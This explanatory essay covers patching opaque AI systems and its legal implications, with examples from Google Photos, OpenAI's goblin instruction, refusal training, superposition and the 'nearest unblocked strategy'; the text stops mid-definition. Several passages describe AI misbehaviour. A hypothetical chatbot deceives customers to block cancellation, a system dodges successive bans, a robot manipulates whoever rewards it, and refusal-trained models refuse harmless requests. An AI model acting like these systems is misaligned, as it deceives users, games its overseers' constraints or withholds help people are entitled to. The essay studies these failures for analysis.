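# Patching opaque algorithms: why added constraints have unforeseen effects and what that means for courts and regulators

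## What is a patch on an opaque algorithm?

In 2015, Google Photos, an app that sorts and labels pictures, labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. Google responded by blocking the label. Eight years later, the app still could not find gorillas in anyone's photos, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

Blocking the label was a patch, which is a change that a developer adds to an existing system to stop a particular failure without rebuilding the system. Developers who patch ordinary software can usually read the code around the change and work out what else it will affect. The image recogniser in Google Photos is harder to patch because it is an opaque algorithm, meaning that its developers can run and measure it but cannot fully explain why it produces its outputs. They therefore cannot fully predict how a patch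 will change those outputs, and a change meant to make the system safer may do nothing or make it more dangerous. This matters to the law because injured people sue over fixes that a manufacturer did not make, courts order companies to change their software, and safety regulators accept software updates as repairs.

Most safety patches add a constraint, which is a requirement that the system avoid some behaviour or always perform it.

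### Written and learned algorithms

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, a law review article on what courts can do when automated systems cause harm, contrast two ways of building such systems. For much of the history of AI, engineers wrote the behaviour out by hand as explicit statements. One of their examples is

$$\forall x\,(\text{is a dog}(x) \Rightarrow \text{number of legs}(x) = 4),$$

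or in English, "for every thing, if that thing is a dog, it has four legs". The statement fails for a dog that has lost a leg. A programmer who hears of the failure finds the line and adds an exception. This works well in a warehouse, where programmers can anticipate most of what a robot will meet. On a city street the list of exceptions never ends.

Machine learning gets around the list. Engineers supply a goal and examples, and a training procedure produces the behaviour. Write the system as a function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input (say, the pixels of a photo) and $w$ is a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them again and again to reduce the average error

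$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for example $i$ and $\ell$ measures how far off the system's answer is. A large language model has billions of weights. No weight carries the label "dog" or "legs", and the same weight usually takes part in computing the answers to many unrelated inputs. There is no line to correct.

Lemley and Casey open their article with a drone that engineers were training to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. It improved for a while, and then, whenever it came near the edge, it began to turn away from the centre and leave. The engineers eventually worked out why. Each time the drone had left the circle during tests, they had switched it off and someone had carried it back inside, so in the training record leaving the circle was a quick way to reach the middle. Nobody had written an instruction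 to leave, so nobody could delete one. (The story comes from a 2014 conference talk, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works, and Lemley and Casey give much the same three when they define a "black box". The first is secrecy, where the owner keeps the code and data to itself. The second is lack of expertise, since most people, including most judges, cannot read code. The third is scale, since the model has too many interacting parts for any human to follow.

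Full disclosure to experts would remove secrecy and lack of expertise as sources of opacity, but not scale. Suppose a court made a company hand over its model's weights, code and all its training data, and appointed excellent engineers to study them. The engineers could run the model as often as they liked and measure whatever they liked, but they still could not tell by reading several billion numbers why it put a particular label on a particular photo. Some companies already publish the weights of their language models, and those models remain opaque in this sense.

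The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues, though, that developers often choose a large, complicated model where a readable one would do. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well. A developer can patch one of those rules and see exactly what the change does. In Rudin's work on electrical grid failures in New York, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the model let her team find and correct faults in the data. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning. She accepts that deep learning brought major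 gains in computer vision, though she holds that designers can build in some interpretability even there. It is much less clear what a readable substitute for a large language model would look like.

Rudin argues that training a second, simpler model to explain a complicated one can give a false account of how the original works. An explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even a close match can rely on different factors. Her example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. It fitted a simple model to COMPAS's outputs, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If that is the case, a patch telling COMPAS to ignore race would have no effect.

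### Where developers attach patches

A patch can change either the model itself or what surrounds it. OpenAI used both kinds in a recent case. In 2026 its language models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures far too often, and the company traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that it offered to users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a patch to the training data, which filtered out examples containing creature-words, and a patch to the training objective, which removed a reward signal that favoured goblins. Such patches affect only models trained with them in place, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. So for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI left the model's weights unchanged and added a written instruction to the input the model receives with each request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after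 OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the model was never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

Developers can also alter a model after its main training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. If a chatbot gives out recipes for explosives, its developer might fine-tune it on a few thousand requests for such recipes, each paired with a refusal. Direct edits change the model without further training. A researcher might look for the weights that matter most when a model names the city where a landmark stands, and overwrite them so that the model names another city. The researcher can also leave the stored weights alone and change the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output. For instance, the researcher might replace an activation vector $h$ with $h + \alpha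 v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some trait such as flattery and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This counts here as altering the model because it changes the computation inside it.

Google's block on "gorilla" is an output filter that sits outside the model. In a 2018 Wired report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company censored the word from searches and image tags and also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The label disappeared even for pictures of actual gorillas, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Google had blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in its training data and promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). It therefore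 applied the patch to the output, although it had blamed the data. An input filter also sits outside the model and might, for example, stop a request that contains the name of a nerve agent before it reaches the model.

In many products the model is one part of a larger program, and developers can add hand-written rules to the rest of it. Lemley and Casey imagine a rule that stops a car if the likelihood that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2%. A learned component estimates the likelihood, and an ordinary line of code compares it with the threshold. An engineer who lowers the threshold to 0.1% knows exactly what the comparison will do, but not how often the learned component will estimate 0.15% for an empty pavement, which would now stop the car.

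Finally, an operator can limit where the system runs, for example by keeping a driverless taxi off certain roads or out of heavy snow. In the extreme case, the operator can withdraw the system entirely, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay after Twitter trolls got it to produce racist posts.

Written instructions, filters, hand-written rules and limits on use all leave the fault in the model, but they can still have large side effects. For example, the model processes an instruction together with the rest of the input, so the instruction can change any part of the output.

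### Hard rules and penalties

Anyone who constrains a system has to decide how absolute the constraint should be. Lemley and Casey describe two ways to put a prohibition into code. One is an IF-THEN statement, such as "if the light is red, then do not enter the intersection." The other is a negative weight, which the system balances against its other goals when it selects an action. (This weight is unrelated to the learned weights $w$.) Lemley and Casey liken the IF-THEN statement to a court order and the negative weight to a price. An infinite negative weight is equivalent to an IF-THEN prohibition, because no benefit can outweigh it. A hard rule is a constraint with an infinite weight, and so has no exceptions, while a penalty is a constraint with a finite weight.

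Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and a truck is coming up behind it too fast to stop. Waiting has an expected harm of 20 units. Driving into the empty intersection has an expected harm of 1, to which the algorithm adds a penalty $P$ for running the light. The car goes if $1 + P < 20$. With $P = 10$ it goes, and with $P = 50$ it stays and the truck hits it. In this situation, any penalty above 19 has the same effect as a hard rule against running the light. But if waiting had an expected harm of 100 units, the car with $P = 50$ would go and a car with a hard rule would still stay.

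Human drivers understand "don't run a red light" to include an unspoken "unless you have a good enough reason and it seems safe". Lemley and Casey point out that a designer can write that "unless" into an IF-THEN statement only by understanding and listing all the exceptions, which is the difficulty that pushed engineers towards machine learning. They therefore expect most systems to use penalties. Penalties are difficult too, because somebody has to choose their size.

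They also write that a robot with an absolute prohibition in its code will always obey it. This seems too strong for a system with learned parts, because the prohibition takes effect only when the system detects the condition that triggers it. If the component that recognises traffic lights misses one red light in a thousand, a ban on running red lights never triggers for that light and the car drives through.

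Penalties in a training objective shape the model's weights during training, but there may be no penalty term left when the finished model runs. Standard training procedures also can't do much with an infinite penalty, so developers use a large finite one. In practice, a true hard rule therefore tends to sit outside the learned part, in a filter or hand-written code. Written instructions are harder to classify. The goblin instruction reads like a hard rule with one exception, but nothing in the software enforces it, and it only makes some outputs less likely. It probably behaves more like a penalty of unknown size. Repeating a prohibition in ordinary code would have no effect, but the goblin instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

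### Three ways a patch can go wrong

With an incomplete fix, the original failure still occurs after the patch. For example, some of Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. A displaced failure is a new failure caused by what the system does instead of the forbidden act. Collateral change is a change in behaviour in situations the patch was not meant to affect. One patch can produce all three.

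Imagine a pharmacy chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a month. In 100 of them someone asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and in 10 of those the bot gives a dangerous answer. The developer fine-tunes it to decline questions about doses. In the following month:

- 2 people who phrase the question unusually still get a dangerous dose (incomplete fix);
- 6 people who ask about doses get no number, and the bot instead suggests another drug that is unsafe for them (displaced failure);
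- 99 people with unrelated questions, such as whether a baby's fever needs a doctor, get a refusal where they used to get useful advice (collateral change).

The developer can find the incomplete fix by rewording the old dose questions, rerunning them and counting the dangerous doses. The count falls from 10 to 2, which looks like success but leaves out the 6 unsafe suggestions. To find those, the developer has to read what the bot now says in place of a dose. Testing dose questions won't reveal the 99 refusals either. Finding them requires comparing the bot before and after the patch on ordinary conversations, without knowing beforehand which topics to check.

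Overall safety is the expected harm across all the situations that the system meets, including those the patch does not address. If situation $s$ comes up with probability $p(s)$ and leads to average harm $h(s)$, then

$$H = \sum_s p(s)\,h(s),$$

and a patch improves overall safety only if it lowers $H$. Count each dangerous dose as 1 unit of harm, each unsafe suggestion as 0.5 and each lost piece of advice as 0.1. Before the patch, the monthly harm from these sources was 10 units. After it, the harm is $2 + 3 + 9.9 = 14.9$ units. The patch removed 80% of the failures it was aimed at and made the chatbot more harmful.

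This result depends heavily on the 0.1. Someone who thinks most of the 99 people will ring a doctor might put the harm of a refusal at 0.01, in which case the total after the patch is about 6 and the patch was worth making. Lemley and Casey run into the same issue when they discuss building legal costs into an algorithm, since different values first have to be put on a common scale. With better testing, the developer would learn that there were 99 refusals, but not how many refusals together do as much harm as one overdose.

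## Why does a change in one place alter behaviour elsewhere?

A learned model computes all its answers from one set of weights, so a patch that adjusts the weights to correct one answer tends to change others too. For a single small training step, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

### The effect of one training step

Take a system $f(x; w)$ whose output is one number, such as a score for how dangerous a request is. Its gradient at $x$, written $\nabla f(x)$, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the output at $x$ changes as that weight changes. Training on $x$ moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

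$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, a small number, and $\ell'$ is the rate at which the error rises as the output rises. Now take $x'$, an input that the developer was not thinking about. To find how far its output moves, multiply the change in each weight by the sensitivity of $f(x')$ to that weight, and add up the results:

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \nabla f(x')\cdot\Delta w = -\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

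Setting $x' = x$ gives the intended change. Dividing one by the other removes $\eta$ and $\ell'$:

$$\frac{\Delta f(x')}{\Delta f(x)} \approx \frac{\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

The product in the numerator is the overlap of the two gradients. If it is zero, the step does not change the output at $x'$. If it is positive, the output at $x'$ moves in the same direction as the output at $x$, and if it is negative, in the opposite direction.

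This is easy to check in a model with two weights. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, so that the gradient at $x$ is $x$ and the formula is exact. Suppose a developer wants to lower the output at $(1,1)$ by 1. The smallest change to the weights that does this is $(-0.5, -0.5)$, because any component at right angles to $(1,1)$ would make the change longer without affecting the output there.

| Input | Overlap with (1,1) | Change in output |
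|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | −3 |

The largest change happens at $(3,3)$, which the developer never looked at.

If the developer is told that the output at $(1,0)$ must not change, they can change the weights by $(0,-1)$ instead. This also lowers the output at $(1,1)$ by 1 and leaves the output at $(1,0)$ alone, but it raises the output at $(1,-1)$ by 1. The output at $(3,3)$ still falls by 3, as it must under any change to the weights that lowers the output at $(1,1)$ by 1. With two weights, the developer can protect only one other input while making this correction. They could protect a great many in a network with billions of weights, but only those that somebody thought to specify.

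Real classifiers produce many numbers at once, one probability per label, and the formula keeps its shape. Yi Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), writes the change in the log-probabilities at $x'$ after one step on $x$ as

$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

In the formula, $G$ is the gap between the current prediction at $x$ and the right answer $y$, $K$ holds the gradient overlaps, and $A$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities still sum to one. The omitted terms shrink with the square of the step size.

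Ren shows this with images of handwritten digits. One step of training on a "4" made the network more likely to label an image of a "9" as 4 but hardly affected an image of a "0", as expected, since a 4 looks more like a 9. Over longer training, learning one digit also affected predictions for the other in pairs that few people would expect, such as 6 and 7 or 2 and 5.

A patch usually takes many steps, and the first-order formula covers only one. The effects of the steps add up if the overlaps stay fairly steady from one step to the next. In Ren's digit experiment, the ranking of which digits affected which stayed relatively stable after a messy early phase. Work on fine-tuning often assumes that the weights stay near their starting point. If they do, a linear approximation of the model around that point describes the whole process, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language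 Models* (2026) sets out. So the formula is a better guide to a light round of fine-tuning than to a long one.

### How overlap shows up in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the same decomposition to language models. They hypothesise that it explains one kind of hallucination that fine-tuning strengthens, where a model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. Training makes a reply more likely after question B, and if the gradients for the two questions overlap, the same reply also becomes more likely after question A. If they are right, a pharmacy chatbot trained to answer dose questions with "please ask your pharmacist" could start giving that reply to questions about opening hours.

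Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training makes a bad reply less likely. Suppose a model gives four possible replies to a request probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the developer pushes down the last. The model computes these probabilities from four underlying scores, and a training step of size 1 on those scores changes the probabilities to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely reply has become more likely, and the two in the middle have together lost almost a third of their probability, although the developer wasn't trying to change them. If the developer wanted one of those two replies, the patch has made it rarer. Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain a known problem with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. If it runs for too long on replies collected beforehand, even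 the preferred ones can become less likely.

Refusal training is the best-measured example of overlap in a safety patch. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic requests, each paired with a refusal. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of toxic requests. All three also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sound bad, such as "how to kill a python process". Early in training, the smallest model became about 10% likely to refuse even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

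Lu and colleagues then estimated the gradient overlaps among 25 toxic, 25 harmless but toxic-sounding, and 25 ordinary prompts, using only the first word of the reply. The overlap between the toxic and toxic-sounding prompts started high and stayed high. That correlation alone would be weak evidence of cause, but they also added a stage before the refusal training that pushed apart the model's internal activations for the two groups. The finished models refused fewer harmless requests while still refusing toxic ones, which is decent evidence that the overlap causes refusals to spread to harmless requests. One of their five tests for needless refusals, XSTest, also supplied the 250 harmless prompts for the extra stage, so the other four tests are stronger evidence.

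Their remedy needs examples of the harmless requests to be protected, as the developer in the two-weight example needed to know about $(1,0)$.

Patches to training data have the same problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes an experiment by Borkar and colleagues on personal information. Deleting some people's details from the training data could make a model memorise more of the details that remained, and adding one person's details increased memorisation of other people's roughly 7.5 times. Whether a model memorises a piece of text depends on which similar pieces of text are in the data. A company that removes one person's records on request may therefore expose somebody else's.

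### Why nobody can list the overlaps in advance

If side effects follow from overlaps, a developer could in principle compute every overlap before applying a patch, but even one takes a great deal of computation. A language model outputs a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, so the full gradient for one prompt is a table with a row per token and a column per weight. With 150,000 tokens and 7 billion weights, that table has about $10^{15}$ entries. Lu and colleagues call the direct computation infeasible at this size and use an approximation.

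Approximations make the overlap for a single pair practical to compute, but there are too many pairs to check them all. The number of possible prompts of just 20 tokens exceeds $10^{100}$. The overlaps also depend on the current weights, so the patch itself makes any earlier list somewhat out of date. Even a complete list would show only how far each output moves, not how much harm that does.

Developers can sample last month's conversations, estimate how much each overlaps with the patch data, and inspect those with the largest overlaps. This would probably have caught the toxic-sounding requests, but it won't find a rare input that doesn't appear in the logs.

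A related method, influence functions, can help a developer trace a side effect to its source once somebody has noticed it. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. The estimate is again a product of two gradients, but with a large matrix between them that accounts for how the rest of the training would readjust. For a model with 7 billion weights, that matrix has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate this as well.

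### Features that share the same units

A shorter list might be enough if the model kept its concepts in separate places. A developer could then change how the model handles explosives by finding and editing the part for explosives, without touching the part for cookery. Early researchers found some units in neural networks that respond to one recognisable thing, but also many that respond strongly to several unrelated things.

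The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores many more features than it has units. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to some concept, and researchers often represent it as a direction in the space of activations. If the hypothesis is right, these directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and the features have to share units.

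The smallest case has three features in two dimensions. Point them 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0),\qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A developer now erases feature 1 by setting the first coordinate of every activation to zero. An input that expresses only feature 2 used to produce the activation $v_2$, but now produces $(0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Its component along the direction of $v_2$ falls from 1 to 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each lose a quarter of their strength.

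Features can overlap much less in larger models. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/64, and erasing one would weaken the other by about 0.02%. Under superposition, an edit therefore puts at risk the features that lie much closer to the edited one than chance would put them, rather than noticeably disturbing everything. A developer might expect biology and chemistry to be this close, and removing hazardous biology from a model can damage its knowledge of chemistry, but other overlaps may be harder to predict.

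*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in very small networks. It described superposition as likely in real models too, but expressed much less confidence that the geometry and training behaviour of the small networks would carry over. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that a unit can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons, even in a network with enough units to give each feature its own.

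The arrangement also seems to be partly accidental. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), pairs of small networks learned from the same 64 features and differed only in their random starting weights. The features that both networks learned were spread across the units differently in each. If large models do the same, a developer who maps the features of one model and then retrains it from scratch has to map them again.

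### What interpretability research can predict

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model has learned and how it computes its outputs. Its main tool for dealing with superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers have recovered millions of features this way, many of them much easier to name than single units. The method has known faults, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, devotes a section to cases where it failed to recover features. This research helps with patching only if developers can use it to predict which features a change will affect.

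Researchers can sometimes predict how fine-tuning will change a model's traits. Barez and colleagues describe work on persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Before any fine-tuning, researchers can measure how strongly each training example points along such a direction and flag the data that would push the model towards that trait. The method covers only traits that somebody has already named.

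Methods without a list mostly work after the change has been made. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) feed the same text to a model before and after a change, find the features that grew or shrank, and have another language model describe them. In tests on three models after training to remove their knowledge about weapons, the method identified with 92% to 98% accuracy which school and university subjects the models had got worse at, against 47% for random guesses. It did worse on emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning leads to harmful answers on unrelated topics. The paper gives its accuracy there as 50% in one place and 68% in another. Although the paper calls this "predicting" side effects, the method needs the changed model, so it could stop a bad patch from being released but can't assess one before it is made.

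Finding out what a patch changed requires comparing the patched model with the old one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examined the 20 features that one round of fine-tuning had shifted most. Eight had become weaker, none of which appeared among the 20 most active features of the fine-tuned model. An auditor who received only the patched version would have seen what the patch added but not the eight features it weakened.

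Tests of where a model represents a concept can mislead. A common test copies part of a model's activations from one run into another and measures how much the output changes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) applies this test to film reviews in a small language model. At the last stage before the output, copying the entire state from a negative review into a positive one changed the answer exactly as much as swapping the reviews would. Copying only the part of the state along a single direction, chosen by a training procedure, changed the answer three times as much. The rest of the state normally offsets part of this effect, and the procedure had selected the direction for its large effect. A developer who edits wherever the measured effect is largest may therefore be relying on a figure that the search method inflated.

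Barez and colleagues write that early methods for overwriting single facts substantially damaged a model's general abilities, and that newer methods have largely reduced this damage. They are more pessimistic about forecasting. Researchers found nearly all the claimed early-warning signs by looking back for precursors once they knew how training had ended. Current methods also explain only a fraction of what a model does, so researchers who find no harmful mechanism may have looked in the wrong part of the model.

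Another way to forecast side effects is to read the fine-tuning data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that give a model an unrelated bad habit, and found 6,575 of them. Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of these datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, where random guessing would score 50%. A frontier language model scored 86%. The search selected for surprising datasets, so the researchers would probably do better on the data for a typical patch. But the problem also arises when nobody is searching for it. Ye and colleagues cite business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest.

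### Systems with several components

Changing a part of the product other than the main model's weights can still alter behaviour elsewhere. In a system with learned parts, each part has adapted to what the others produce, including their faults. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything."

Under the rule from Lemley and Casey, a car stops when the estimated likelihood of a pedestrian stepping out exceeds 0.2%. If the component that makes the estimate has always doubled the true figure, it gives 0.3% when the true likelihood is 0.15%, and the car stops. Once an engineer corrects the component, it gives 0.15% and the car drives on. The car now takes more risks with pedestrians even though nobody has changed the braking rule, and a test of the component alone would show only that its estimates had become more accurate.

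The slogan is an overstatement if taken literally, because the output at $(1,-1)$ did not change and many parts of a real product do not interact. It works better as a default, where engineers assume that a change has consequences elsewhere until a test gives them reason to think otherwise.

Rules in ordinary code interact too, although engineers can read every one of them. Among $n$ rules there are

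$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might conflict, since each of the $n$ rules pairs with $n-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. Ten rules make 45 pairs, 20 make 190, and 100 make 4,950. Patches arrive one at a time, and the hundred-and-first rule brings 100 new pairs with it. Some conflicts need three rules to meet, and 100 rules contain 161,700 groups of three.

The pharmacy chatbot might have one rule never to state a dose and another to tell anyone in an emergency exactly what to do. Each rule is sensible and passes its own tests, but they conflict when someone with a severe allergic reaction asks whether to use a second adrenaline pen, because telling that person what to do means stating a dose. If both rules are absolute, the chatbot has no permitted answer. If each rule instead carries a penalty for breaking it, the chatbot will break the one with the smaller penalty, and whoever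 set the penalties may never have considered this case.

Most pairs of rules are harmless, and engineers can dismiss many quickly because the rules apply in different circumstances. They can also rank the rules, so that the emergency rule overrides the dose rule. A ranking guarantees that the system always has an answer, but somebody must notice a pair to rank it sensibly. When the rules are written instructions to a language model, the ranking is another instruction that the model may not follow.

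### Do filters outside the model escape the problem?

A filter does not change the model's weights, so the gradient argument does not apply to it. If a filter blocks 50 requests out of a million and passes the rest through unaltered, the model's output for the other 999,950 is exactly what it would have been without the filter. Fine-tuning does not guarantee this. A developer who mainly fears unknown changes elsewhere in the model's behaviour therefore has a good reason to prefer a filter.

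A filter can change what users get from a product even if the underlying model stays the same. Google's block on "gorilla" did not change its image recogniser, but users could no longer find pictures of gorillas. When a filter looks for something rare, it can block more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 of a million daily requests seek help with a nerve agent, and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly stopping 0.1% of the others. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, some of which may come from doctors treating a poisoning.

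Changing a model's output can also affect other programs that use it. For example, a hospital system might send each patient's notes to a language model and store the list of medicines it returns. The model's developer then adds an output filter for the names of certain opioids. For a patient on fentanyl, the filter now returns an empty list, which the next program treats as "takes no medicines". The model is as accurate as before, and the developer may not know that the hospital's program exists.

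Many filters are themselves learned classifiers, so patching them brings back the problem of overlap. Training a filter to pass one request it wrongly blocked will also change how it classifies others. A filter can also affect later versions of the main model. If the developer trains a new version on logs of past conversations, it learns from the filter's refusals in those logs.

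## What does a system do instead when an action is forbidden?

Google had a good reason to block "chimpanzee" as well as "gorilla" in its photo app. Suppose the app shows the most likely label, and for one photo of a person the image recogniser gives "gorilla" a probability of 60%, "chimpanzee" 25% and "person" 10%. Blocking only "gorilla" leaves the ranking of the other labels unchanged, so the app would show "chimpanzee", which is just as offensive.

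The same thing happens in any system that picks the option with the highest score. Write $A$ for the available actions, $U(a)$ for the score that the system gives to action $a$, and $F$ for the actions that a patch forbids. After the patch, the system picks

$$a' = \arg\max_{a \in A \setminus F} U(a),$$

which is the highest-scoring action among those that remain. This action cannot score higher than the old choice did, but nothing in the formula limits how much harm it does. If the system already chose the least harmful action every time, a ban could never reduce harm, because removing options cannot produce a better one. So a ban can help only where the system's score leaves something out, and then only if the replacement does less harm than the original.

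### Nearest unblocked strategy

When an action is forbidden, a system often does something similar instead. In a hypothetical example, a subscription company trains a chatbot to stop customers from cancelling, and scores each kind of reply by how many customers out of 100 stay.

| Reply | Customers who stay |
|---|---|
| Claims that the cancellation page is down | 60 |
| Claims that cancelling takes 90 days | 55 |
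| Transfers the customer to a queue that nobody answers | 50 |
| Offers a discount | 30 |

When the company discovers and forbids the first reply, the chatbot moves to the second. When the company then forbids all false statements, the chatbot moves to the queue, which involves none. The top three replies all score well because they make it hard to leave, and banning one of them does not change that. Similarly, penalising the visible signs of misconduct can remove the signs without stopping the misconduct.

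The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the action a system takes in place of a forbidden one the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of a system whose goal is human happiness, measured in people's brains. At first the system tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it finds the option of giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. Later it finds cocaine, then a new drug on nobody's list, then paying others to administer heroin, then an advertising campaign for heroin. After each patch its behaviour looks acceptable until it becomes capable enough to find another option, so a test run straight after the patch would reveal no problem.

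Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. The first is that the system searches for actions that serve some goal, so blocking one result leads it to others that serve the same goal. The second is that there are too many alternatives for the designers to list, and the third is that the designers lack an exact test for a good outcome. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because it has only nine squares and no other square works almost exactly like the centre if the centre is banned. Chess doesn't meet the third, because a program can have an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to keep adding patches to tell it which positions are good.

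*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered the 1981 US championship of Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. His program Eurisko had developed his fleet over some 10,000 simulated battles. Most opponents brought about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and clumsy, and it won easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982. By Lenat's account, a fleet's agility now counted, and Eurisko responded by sinking its own damaged ships, which raised the agility of the remaining fleet. It won again, and the organisers said they would end the tournament if it won a third time.

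The rule change patched the game rather than Eurisko, but it also closed off a winning option. Lenat helped Eurisko find the replacements. Johnson quotes his estimate that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, since he had encouraged promising ideas and weeded out mistakes. The case is therefore better evidence about rules than about machines. In *How David Beats Goliath*, a post on game design, Koster quotes Lenat's conclusion that any finite set of rules is "a very incomplete approximation of reality".

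A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then restrain it with special-purpose penalties. The commenter treats the heroin story as a reason to avoid systems with explicit, hand-written goals, rather than as a problem that developers will run into. Yudkowsky replies that other designs would probably turn out to maximise something too, once somebody worked out the details. The commenter seems right that the story describes a strange way to build an AI system. But developers do add narrow prohibitions to systems already in use, as OpenAI did with goblins, and some tendency to search for high scores is enough to produce a weaker version of the problem.

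### Could the system learn what the bans have in common?

The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* starts with a cleaning robot that is forbidden to break white vases and breaks a blue one instead, which a person would not do. Its owner then forbids breaking blue vases, and then red ones. The post proposes treating the bans as examples and training the robot to infer the general restriction behind them. More ambitiously, a robot might learn from "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it should not imprison small children. The post leaves open whether this broader inference would work.

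In the discussion underneath, one commenter is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this works only if the designer's intended rule is the simpler one. If a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "do whatever gets the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits all the examples, and a capable robot could follow it by manipulating the person.

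The refusal training that Lu and colleagues measured suggests that learned restrictions spread beyond their training examples, but not always to the right cases, since the models also refused harmless requests that merely sounded toxic. If a developer replaces a list of bans with a learned restriction, the system will probably turn to fewer close substitutes for the forbidden act, but its other behavior will change more in unintended ways.

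### A general rule against harm

A designer could try to define harm and forbid that, rather than ban harmful acts one at a time. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried this for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one example, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

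Their main tool is a constraint called *dont-disturb*. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world when the program receives its order, and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th action of its plan. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies *dont-disturb*$(C)$ if, for every instance $c$ of the condition $C$,

$$c \text{ true in } W_0 \;\Rightarrow\; c \text{ true in } W_j \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, n.$$

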